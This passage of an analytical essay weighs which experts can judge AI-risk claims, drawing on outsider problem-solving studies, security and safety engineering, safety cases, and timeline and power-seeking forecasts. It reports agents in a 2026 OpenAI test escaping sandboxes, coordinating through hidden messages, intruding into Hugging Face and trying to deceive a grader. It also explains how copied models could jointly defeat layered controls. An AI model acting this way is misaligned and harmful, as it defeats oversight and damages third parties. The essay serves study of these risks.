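The solvers chose their own problems. The crystallographer could skip everything she knew nothing about and stop at the one problem that looked familiar. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that success rises with distance only up to a point and then falls, but people who were too far from a problem to solve it seldom entered, so the survey could not detect any such fall. They used a model to correct for who chose to submit, but it could use only what the website recorded, such as the size of the prize and how many problems a person had opened before.

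The companies had also removed the problems that specialists find easy. Suppose a firm's chemists solve 95 of every 100 problems and post the other five. If physicists then do better than outside chemists on those five, we still don't know who would have done better on the 95, though it would probably have been the chemists. Jeppesen and Lakhani also suggest that the companies' scientists may have preferred unusual answers when they judged the entries, because they had already tried the usual ones.

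The survey also has a weakness, because people rated their distance from the problem after they had submitted, when many must have known the result. Someone who has just won $30,000 for a toxicology problem may understate how much toxicology she knew because she likes the idea of having won as an outsider.

### The best of many attempts

A contest can benefit from outsiders even if the average outsider is much worse than the average specialist, because the company running it needs only one good answer.

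Suppose a company needs a catalyst. Any chemist has a 20 per cent chance of finding one, but all chemists learnt the same method, so it will work for all of them or for none. An outsider has only a 5 per cent chance, but each outsider tries something different. The chance that at least one of ten outsiders succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

| People who try | Chance that a chemist succeeds | Chance that an outsider succeeds |
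|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 20% | 92% |

If the company's own chemists have already tried the standard method and failed, the chemists' column falls to zero, while the outsiders' column stays the same. A firm that turns to InnoCentive is in roughly this position. Real chemists don't all think alike, and real outsiders share some ideas, so the actual difference is smaller, but it should be in the same direction.

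Lakhani and colleagues found that a problem was more likely to be solved if the people who submitted solutions had a wider range of scientific interests between them. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of different interests raised the probability by 39 per cent. Once they allowed for this, the number of submissions made no clear difference. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because more submissions usually bring in more interests.

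This doesn't justify trusting any particular outsider. In the example, an outsider picked at random fails 19 times out of 20, and the real figures are very similar. The 166 problems attracted about 1,640 submissions, of which 75 (under 5 per cent) won a prize. Everyone who submitted thought the problem worth their time, so someone drawn at random from the 80,000 would surely have done worse.

The company can tolerate this failure rate because it loses little more on a bad submission than the time its scientists spend assessing it. Most of the wasted effort falls on the losers, who each put in 33 hours on average. By contrast, a newspaper reader who comes across a confident physicist writing about epidemics sees only one submission and has no laboratory in which to find out whether it is one of the 5 per cent.

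### Carpenters, roofers and skaters

*Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation* (Franke, Poetz and Schreier, 2014) reports an experiment that avoids the problem of people choosing what to work on. The researchers looked for groups that share a difficulty but have little else in common, and settled on carpenters, roofers and inline skaters. People in all three groups often don't wear their safety gear because it is so uncomfortable. Carpenters sweat under their breathing masks, roofers' safety belts dig into the skin, and kneepads restrict skaters' movement.

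Interviewers telephoned 71 people from each group and gave everyone all three problems in random order, with five minutes for each. This produced 639 ideas, a third of them from people working on their own group's gear. Experienced people from each trade or sport then rated the ideas for their own gear without knowing where each idea came from.

Differences in talent between the groups can't explain the result, because everyone answered as both an insider and an outsider. Outsiders' ideas were more novel on average but less suited to immediate use. The gain in novelty was almost two-thirds as large as the gain from asking *lead users*, people who run into a need earlier than most and often build their own solutions. The gain from asking outsiders was larger when the groups were further apart, as roofers and skaters are, and was especially large among the most novel ideas.

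This supports the best-of-many argument quite well, since a contest depends on its best entries. But the raters judged novelty partly by how much an idea differed from what was already on sale in their market. A skater can therefore score well with roofers by suggesting something that every skating shop stocks. This benefits roofers, but it doesn't require the skater to be especially creative. Nobody built the gear, so the experiment can't show how many of the novel ideas would have worked.

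Franke and colleagues also did much of the outsiders' work for them. Before asking anyone for ideas, they searched for groups whose problems had the same structure and interviewed 30 experts to confirm the match.

### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Outsiders may find it harder to contribute to a field that changes quickly. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, tested the related idea that generalists do relatively well in slow-moving fields and specialists in fast-moving ones. They argue that specialists in a slow field gradually use up the good combinations of what they know, which gives an advantage to people who can borrow from elsewhere. In a fast field, they argue, specialists can absorb new results and see what those results make possible, while generalists struggle to keep up with several fields at once.

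This is hard to test by comparing fast fields with slow ones, because good researchers also make their fields move faster. The three researchers needed a field that sped up for an outside reason, and they found one in theoretical mathematics. The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians but kept them from publishing abroad or working with foreigners. Around 1990 their results suddenly became available. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, told the *New York Times* that he had asked everyone in America who might help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. A Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

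Soviet mathematicians had been further ahead in some subjects, such as integral equations, than in others. The study therefore compares subjects that received many new results with subjects that received few. It follows 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000 and measures how widely each had published before the collapse:

diversification = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares of a person's papers in each of 33 subjects)

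A person who published in only one subject scores 0 and counts as a specialist. Someone who divided her papers equally between two subjects scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.29, which is just enough to count as a generalist. Teodoridis and colleagues then measured how the gap between the two groups changed after 1989 in the most affected subjects, and subtracted the change in the other subjects. This removes any general trend in favour of specialists.

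As the researchers had predicted, generalists performed best where the pace was slower, and specialists gained the advantage where it had increased. The study measured performance by the number of papers, weighted by citations, and the number of papers among the 5 per cent most cited. Specialists in the faster subjects also became more desirable as collaborators. The researchers suggest that some of the specialists' advantage may therefore have come from attracting help and attention rather than from having better ideas.

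The researchers expect the pattern to hold much more widely. Roberto (2018), in *Generalists vs. Specialists*, quotes an article in which they give oil, gas and mining as examples of slow-moving fields where generalists should do well. AI research moves about as fast as any field can, so by the same argument it should favour specialists. That seems plausible for producing new results in machine learning. But the "generalists" in this study were all professional mathematicians, and many of them worked in only two or three branches of the subject. They were closer to an AI researcher who studies both vision and language than to a lawyer or an economist who takes up AI.

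The study also measures who writes influential papers, not who judges claims well. A statistician can still use her methods for checking a benchmark result after the models change, although her knowledge of the models goes out of date.

The InnoCentive result doesn't contradict this one. The crystallographer was a specialist, and she didn't have to keep up with toxicology because the company had told her what it needed to know.

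### A test that anyone can pass

The company's scientists knew which approaches had already failed and what a useful answer would have to do. They put the relevant parts of that knowledge into the problem description, and they judged the submissions. The outsider supplied only the solution, so she could succeed with very little knowledge of the company's field.

The contests worked only if the company could recognise a good answer. One firm offered $45,000 for a mixture of alcohol and water with a flash point above 60 °C, meaning that its vapour must not catch fire below that temperature. A technician can test this by heating the mixture, holding a flame to it and reading the thermometer. The result doesn't depend on who proposed the mixture, so the firm doesn't need to know the solver's background. Jeppesen and Lakhani regard such a clear criterion as essential for solving problems through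 a market.

Not every contest had such a good check. For 42 per cent of the problems, the company asked only for a theoretical proposal. One prize of $5,000 was for suggesting five biological targets for treating obesity. Finding out whether a drug aimed at a new target helps patients can take many years and a series of clinical trials, so the company's scientists had to decide which suggestions looked promising. A problem like this counts as solved in the records if the company found a proposal good enough to pay for. The people making that judgment knew the field and were spending their employer's money, but their judgment is a weaker check than a thermometer reading.

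For many questions about AI risk and its governance, there is no way to try out every proposed answer and keep the one that works. If a government asked 50 people from different fields how to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI, the variety might well make it more likely that one of them had the right answer. But the government would have to choose by reading the arguments and asking what each author knew about the subject, and a wider range of answers would make that choice harder.

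## Security and safety engineers judging AI risk

Security engineers try to stop people from breaking into a system or misusing it, so they assume an opponent who is looking for weaknesses. Safety engineers try to prevent accidents such as chemical leaks and plane crashes, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Both professions have spent decades working out how to judge a system when it is too dangerous to wait and see whether it fails, a problem that InnoCentive's clients rarely faced. People from both professions now make claims about AI risk.

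### Attackers and accidents

A security engineer usually starts with a threat model, a description of what she wants to protect, who might attack it, and what they can do. A bank worried about strangers guessing customers' passwords needs different defences from one worried about its own staff. If the threat model leaves out an attacker, the defences can work as designed and still fail to stop that attacker.

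To think of such attackers, engineers need the habit that the security expert Bruce Schneier describes in *The Security Mindset* (2008). Engineers usually think about how to make things work, he writes, while security people think about how someone could make them fail. In one of his examples, a student collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name, and realised that a thief could do the same. Schneier thinks this habit is harder to teach than technical knowledge and that people in any career would benefit from it.

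The example supports the narrower claim that the security mindset can show that an attack is possible without showing that it is likely. The student didn't need to know anything about the car trade to notice the weakness, but whether the dealership should change its procedure depends on how often people steal cars this way and who pays when they do. Schneier himself wonders about the dealership's liability and insurance, and he classes such questions as domain expertise. Pat Cahalan, a reader commenting on the essay, adds that natural or freak failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, and that in those cases it is better to listen to the ordinary engineer.

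Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They list the conditions that could lead to harm, then work out what could cause each one and how to prevent it. Traditional methods focus on parts that fail, such as a stuck valve. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that these methods miss accidents in which every part does what its designers specified.

NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. Investigators thought the jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent made the sensors signal a landing. The software then, as programmed, shut off the engines, about 40 metres above the ground. Nothing had broken, but the designers hadn't allowed for how the legs and the software would interact.

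Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. She maps who or what controls each part of a system, including the managers and regulators, and asks when each command would be dangerous. A controller can cause harm by giving a command in the wrong circumstances, failing to give it, giving it too early or late, or stopping it too soon. For example, shutting off the lander's engines is safe once it has landed but would make it crash during descent.

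### Three barriers that share a weakness

Both professions protect systems with several layers of defence. Suppose an accident can happen only if three barriers fail at once, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01³). Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a common cause that disables all three, as a flood might disable every backup generator in a power station. Then

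P(all three fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007

or about once in a thousand times. The common cause accounts for almost all of that risk, so another barrier with the same weakness is nearly useless:

| Design | If failures are independent | If some have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three barriers, a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Four barriers, a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
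| Three barriers, a twentieth of failures shared | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

An AI developer might rely on training a model to behave well, on a second model that monitors it, and on a computer environment meant to contain it. If the monitor is a copy of the first model, whatever misleads one may well mislead the other. If the same AI system faces every barrier, its ability to find flaws is also a common cause of failure, because a system good enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the rest.

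The usual calculation is even less accurate when several copies of a model work together. Suppose 1,200 copies each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting past each of three barriers. If each copy must get past all three alone, the chance that any succeeds is about 1 in 800. But if a copy that gets past one barrier can tell the others how, the group needs only one success at each. The chance that a given barrier holds against all 1,200 copies is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000, so the group is almost certain to get past all three. Real copies would often try the same things, which would reduce their chances, but they could also try more than once.

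### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models with tools for acting on a computer, could find and exploit software weaknesses. It switched off some of the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are meant to be isolated, but they got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, while trying to do well on the test, the agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to attack it.

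OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, lists separate lessons for security and for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

The isolation was plainly inadequate, which is a security judgment. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but both protections depended on one shared service that supplied software packages. The agents used it to leave messages for one another and to get online. A security engineer could have looked for this common cause of failure on a plan of the network without knowing how to train a model. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose.

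OpenAI also had more than one chance to prevent the break-in. Agents were leaving each other notes by mid-May, and later that month an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents began getting online through a different weakness in the same service. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

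Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) identifies gaps in monitoring and governance. Some people at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know how significant it was, a pattern that an accident investigator of Leveson's school would recognise.

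A plan of the network can't explain why the agents behaved as they did. To find out, OpenAI studied records of the models' training, actions and written reasoning. It found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents also became more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked. In training, some had earned rewards by copying a hidden answer or getting round a restriction, which taught them to do it again.

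Hugging Face's security team had to investigate from outside OpenAI. In an account that Schneier (2026) quotes in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, the company says it recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions and believes the whole break-in was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then studied the agents' reasoning at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, that they had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, and that they spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Both accounts may be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop agents that already knew how to cheat and were trying to deceive the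 scorer.

Schneier's comments show what a security expert's knowledge does and doesn't cover. In an essay republished on 3 August, he called the incident a major security failure, and OpenAI's report confirmed this. He also wrote that the model stole the answers because it didn't understand how stealing differed from solving the puzzles. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later finding that the models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader and described these attempts openly in their written reasoning. Schneier also thought the unreleased model was almost certainly GPT-6, but OpenAI describes it as a research prototype that it never intended to release.

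The outside check on OpenAI's explanation was limited. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at the company, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier, so readers must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of its origins. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to conduct or at least review such investigations, and to ask how training produced the agents' motives.

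### Does alignment need the security mindset?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for years that alignment calls for the same way of thinking as computer security. He describes this mindset in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI. The easier half is "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder half is designing a system so that its security depends on as few assumptions as possible.

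For example, an ordinary paranoid hides the file of users' passwords where intruders can't easily read it. A better designer stores only a scrambled version of each password, from which the original is very hard to recover, so she no longer has to assume that nobody will ever reach the file. By this standard, OpenAI's repairs in early July were ordinary paranoia, because they blocked the routes its agents had already used. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the shared service from that research environment.

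In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the security expert says the mindset matters most for a very new kind of system, where designers have to invent their own best practices. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI is such a system. He argues, roughly, that training searches for whatever earns a high score, and a capable AI system searches for whatever achieves its goal. He expects such a search to find flaws in the goal or the safeguards that nobody had imagined, just as an attacker would. He also thinks that if the system is powerful enough, its developers may not survive their first serious mistake, so they can't rely on finding and fixing flaws one at a time.

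The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) denies in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that deep learning, the method behind current AI models, is analogous to computer security. He thinks current methods may well be able to give AI systems human values. Neural networks do tolerate mistakes that would ruin ordinary software. One wrong character in a password check may let anyone log in, but deleting a few of the billions of numbers in a language model usually changes very little.

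There is also no attacker at the start of training, because an untrained network has no aims. Pope compares training to bringing up children, and thinks a security mindset would be a terrible way to give a child good values. A reader replying to *My objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* disagrees, at least about teaching, arguing that a good curriculum needs carefully chosen examples so that pupils reliably learn the right rule and not another rule that also fits them.

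The July incident supports Yudkowsky's analogy as far as containment is concerned. OpenAI designed its controls to limit what ordinary research programs could reach, but the programs inside were capable attackers that worked together. Anyone who gives tools to a capable agent should probably include that agent in the threat model, even if nobody intends it to attack anything.

The evidence on training is more mixed. Some of OpenAI's tasks had rewarded agents for getting round a restriction, a mistake of the kind the reader's curriculum designer would try to avoid. But OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to attack the test's infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This supports Pope's view, since it suggests that an easy, imprecise correction can greatly improve a model's behaviour, whereas such a correction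 would hardly ever fix a flaw in a password check.

A security engineer would then ask about the remaining cases. If one agent in 10 attacked the infrastructure before the correction, a hundredfold improvement would leave one in 1,000. With 1,200 agents, there would still be a 70 per cent chance that at least one attacked. The starting numbers are invented, but they show how a large average improvement can leave a developer with a serious problem if one failure is enough to cause it.

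None of this tests the last step in Yudkowsky's argument, that the first serious mistake could be fatal. OpenAI made a serious mistake and had time to repair it. Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that the incident is weak evidence about the much more powerful systems he has in mind. But his premise about how powerful AI will become depends on a view of how AI will develop. Experience in computer security may help someone follow the argument, but it gives no special knowledge of whether that premise is true.

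### Safety cases

Safety engineers often have to defend their conclusions in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument applies only to that context. OpenAI says that the review system in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, so a safety case for ChatGPT could have been sound without covering the laboratory where the company was testing its models.

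In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. The developer lists the ways a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, chooses test tasks that represent them, and shows that the model fails those tasks. This argument stops working once models pass the tests. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues at the institute and Redwood Research therefore assume that a model may try to leak secret data, and argue that the developer's controls would stop it.

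Their evidence comes from a "red team", people who build models to defeat the controls in a test. The argument holds only if the red team's models are as good at defeating the controls as the real model could be, and if the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test. Both conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in the shared service that nobody had known about, and a red team that missed those weaknesses would have produced reassuring results.

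In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should prepare safety cases before they train frontier models, the most capable ones. Because the model wouldn't exist yet, the case would have to rely on evidence from earlier models, the developer's ability to contain the new one, and plans for stopping the training. This evidence is weaker than tests of the model itself, but preparing the case before training makes sense. OpenAI's agents first tried to get round their internet restrictions during training runs in May, so a case written only before release would have come too late. Laws could also require outside auditors to check safety cases, though auditors can miss problems too.

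The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had recently drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry. His report, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

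The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. According to the report, as excerpted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems left many hazards open, some with only a vague suggestion of further work, and didn't tell its customer how many there were. The customer was therefore more confident than it would have been without a safety case.

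In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". The faults he listed included great length, obscure language, audits that checked only procedure, and too little advice from the people who operated the equipment. His inquiry had recommended calling the documents "Risk Cases", presumably because people who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a presentation by the MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator it set up, but it rejected the new name.

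AI developers could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake. They can point to millions of people who use a model every day without disaster, but a new model or a new set of tools may behave quite differently. A reader can check a safety case for the same faults Haddon-Cave found. If it lists no unresolved hazards, or doesn't state what result would show its main claim to be false, it was probably written to reassure.

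Some safety engineers think AI developers have adopted the profession's vocabulary but not its standards. Heidy Khlaaf, who has worked on the safety of nuclear plants, argued in a 2023 paper on assessing AI risks that developers confuse safety with alignment. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't harm people or their surroundings, regardless of what its makers intended. The Mars lander's software did what its programmers told it to do, and an AI system could likewise do what its developer intended and still injure someone.

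Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's approach in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions, so testing a model alone cannot establish it. In the July incident, for example, the same models would have been much less dangerous if the barriers around them had been better and staff had stopped the test in June.

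Khlaaf and Dobbe can credibly say that a developer's evidence wouldn't satisfy a regulator of aircraft or nuclear plants. A defender of the developers could reply that the older methods assume engineers can specify what each part should do, which nobody can do for a language model. This explains why the evidence is poor, but it doesn't make it any better. Khlaaf goes further in a 2025 paper with Sarah West, where they call existential risks from AI speculative. They may be right, but people can know how to judge a safety case without knowing how likely those risks are.

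### From a weak barrier to the odds of catastrophe

In May 2023, Schneier signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Days later, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had meant to say that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear war among the risks worth taking seriously, and he regretted overlooking the word "extinction".

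He has since endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling it a sober treatment of real risks that sceptics and believers both need to understand. He doesn't say that he accepts its conclusion, so it would be a mistake to count him as a security expert who predicts extinction. Even if he did predict it, we couldn't use his record in cryptography and network security to decide whether to believe him.

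A security engineer's alarm about a system is weak evidence that it will collapse. A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked at a consulting firm points out that big companies are often bad at preventing fraud and survive anyway. They lose some money every year, but installing every precaution their experts want would cost more. The comparison is limited because a bank can recover from many small frauds, while nobody recovers from extinction. Still, it shows that anyone who argues from "this barrier will fail" to "we will all die" also has to show how much harm the failure would cause and why nobody would contain it.

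Safety engineers can estimate the probability of an aircraft disaster because they have records of millions of flights and of the parts that failed on them. No such record exists for AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. An engineer can still combine guesses about each step toward disaster into one probability, but the calculation won't make the guesses more reliable. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament faced much the same problem.

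She can't tell from her experience when more dangerous abilities will arrive either. Schneier wrote in a 2018 book that he expected us to see new security risks from AI coming long before they arrived. With OpenAI's agents, there was about two months' warning. That partly supports him, but the people who could have acted on the warning didn't recognise it.

His claim in August 2026 that every attempt at control is futile also goes beyond his expertise in places. He knows from the history of encryption how hard it is to keep software inside a country once people can copy it, and that knowledge applies directly to AI models anyone can download. But he dismisses both export controls on computer chips and pauses in AI research. Chips are physical goods that few companies can make, and whether governments would honour an agreement to pause is a question about diplomacy.

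A security engineer can credibly say that if agents are as capable as those OpenAI tested, they will probably get past barriers like the ones it used. Other engineers can check this claim by attacking a copy of the test environment. A safety engineer can say which failures a developer has overlooked and whether its evidence supports its conclusion. Either could reasonably advise a company to stop a test on those grounds, without knowing how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

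## Research analysts' reports on AI timelines, takeoff and power-seeking

Since 2020, a small group of research analysts has tried to estimate when dangerous AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe, questions that security engineers can't answer from experience. The analysts combine evidence from fields such as neuroscience, growth economics and machine learning in an explicit model, then publish the model with its probabilities and, usually, other people's reviews.

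Three of the most influential reports came from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know what to fund. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates that the foundation held most of the money in AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, who had studied computer science, wrote about when powerful AI would arrive. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote about whether AI would take power from humans. Tom Davidson, who had studied physics and philosophy, wrote about how quickly AI would go from doing some of our work to doing all of it. All three needed facts from fields they had not trained in.

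### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra tried to estimate when someone could train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She split the question into how much training compute this would take and when someone could afford it.

Nobody could measure the first quantity, so she estimated it from biology. The simplest comparison is with one human life. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. That was only about ten times the compute used for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Developers had passed it by early 2023 without producing transformative AI. At the other extreme, she added up the computation in the nervous systems of every animal that has ever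 lived and got well over 10⁴⁰ operations.

Her more plausible anchors lay in between. For these she imagined a neural network about as powerful as a brain and asked how much training it would need:

training compute = operations per second of thought × seconds of thought per example × number of examples

The middle term is how long the network works on a task before it gets feedback on its performance. That might be ten seconds for a simple question or a month for a research project. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so this choice alone changes the answer by the same factor.

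According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90 per cent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Davidson, who reused her distribution, puts its middle at about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's median date was 2053.

Splitting the question this way takes no special knowledge of brains or computers, but estimating nearly every number in the model does. The brain estimate came from an earlier report by Carlsmith, who had consulted neuroscientists. His main range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a factor of 10,000. Critics objected that the evolutionary anchor leaves out the environment the animals lived in, and simulating it could take many orders of magnitude more compute.

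In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman objected to how Cotra combined the anchors. Suppose one method gives 10³⁰ operations and another gives 10³⁴, each accurate to within a factor of 100 or so. If they are independent measurements of the same quantity, a statistician would combine them into an estimate near 10³², with less uncertainty than either had alone. Cotra's averaging instead keeps a peak at each estimate, which is reasonable if you think one method is right but don't know which. But when one anchor gives 10²⁴ and another gives more than 10⁴⁰, the main task is deciding which to throw out, and averaging postpones that decision.

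### The input that failed

Cotra's second question can be scored because researchers have kept measuring the trends it depended on. Developers gain *effective compute* when they buy more computing power and when better algorithms let them do more with each operation. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The actual rate was about 10.7-fold, according to John Crox's 2025 comparison with Epoch AI's data, reported in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026).

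The gap between GPT-3 and 10³⁶ operations is about 13 orders of magnitude. At a constant rate, the crossing takes 13 divided by the logarithm of annual growth:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 23 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms improving as fast as in her main source | 4.6-fold | 20 |
| Epoch AI's measurements | 10.7-fold | 13 |

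(Cotra expected spending to slow down eventually, so her own median came later than the first row implies.)

About three-quarters of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year but which improved by about 200 per cent. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to about two and a half years, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need. That argument was sensible in general, but it led her to adjust in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy one.

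Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, which let others find the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to her warning, and Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI testing company Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. Hobbhahn also complained that she had entered key rates as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. She gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

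Alexander thinks the model did well apart from this error, because Davidson's extension of it gives 2030 when it uses the measured rates. That date matches current opinion, but it hasn't been checked against an outcome. He also says the anchors fit how far AI still seems to have to go, which nobody can measure. Alexander is hardly a neutral judge, since he helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicts very early dates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it badly wrong. That verdict is premature too, because no one will know the requirement until somebody meets it.

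Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole approach. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new method of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such method has appeared so far. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's. He now looks closer to right than Cotra about the timing.

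### Carlsmith's six premises

Cotra asked only when powerful AI would arrive. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked whether it would lead to existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined existential catastrophe roughly as a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential. He focused on systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at something that confers power, such as science, strategy or hacking.

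He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
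4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5 per cent. Small changes add up. If each of the first five numbers were 10 percentage points higher, the answer would be 12 per cent, and if each were 10 points lower it would be under 2 per cent. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave about 1 and 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

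A philosopher's training is useful for most of this work. Carlsmith defines his terms, separates claims that other writers had treated as one, and says what would make each one false. The training is less useful for estimating the probabilities. He took the first partly from Open Philanthropy's other research on timelines, so mistakes in that research could affect his estimate. The third depends on how machine learning will work decades from now, and the fourth and fifth depend on how companies and governments behave in a crisis.

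Twelve people reviewed the report. At least four were philosophers who did not specialise in the fields needed to judge the middle premises. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 per cent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median was about 3 per cent.

Reviewers disagreed even about the first premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it a probability of only 25 per cent, but in 2024 he published a widely read argument that human-level AI was plausible by 2027.

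In 2023 a group of superforecasters also judged the premises. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. His employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the exercise. In the table, Kokotajlo is Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer who later led *AI 2027*:

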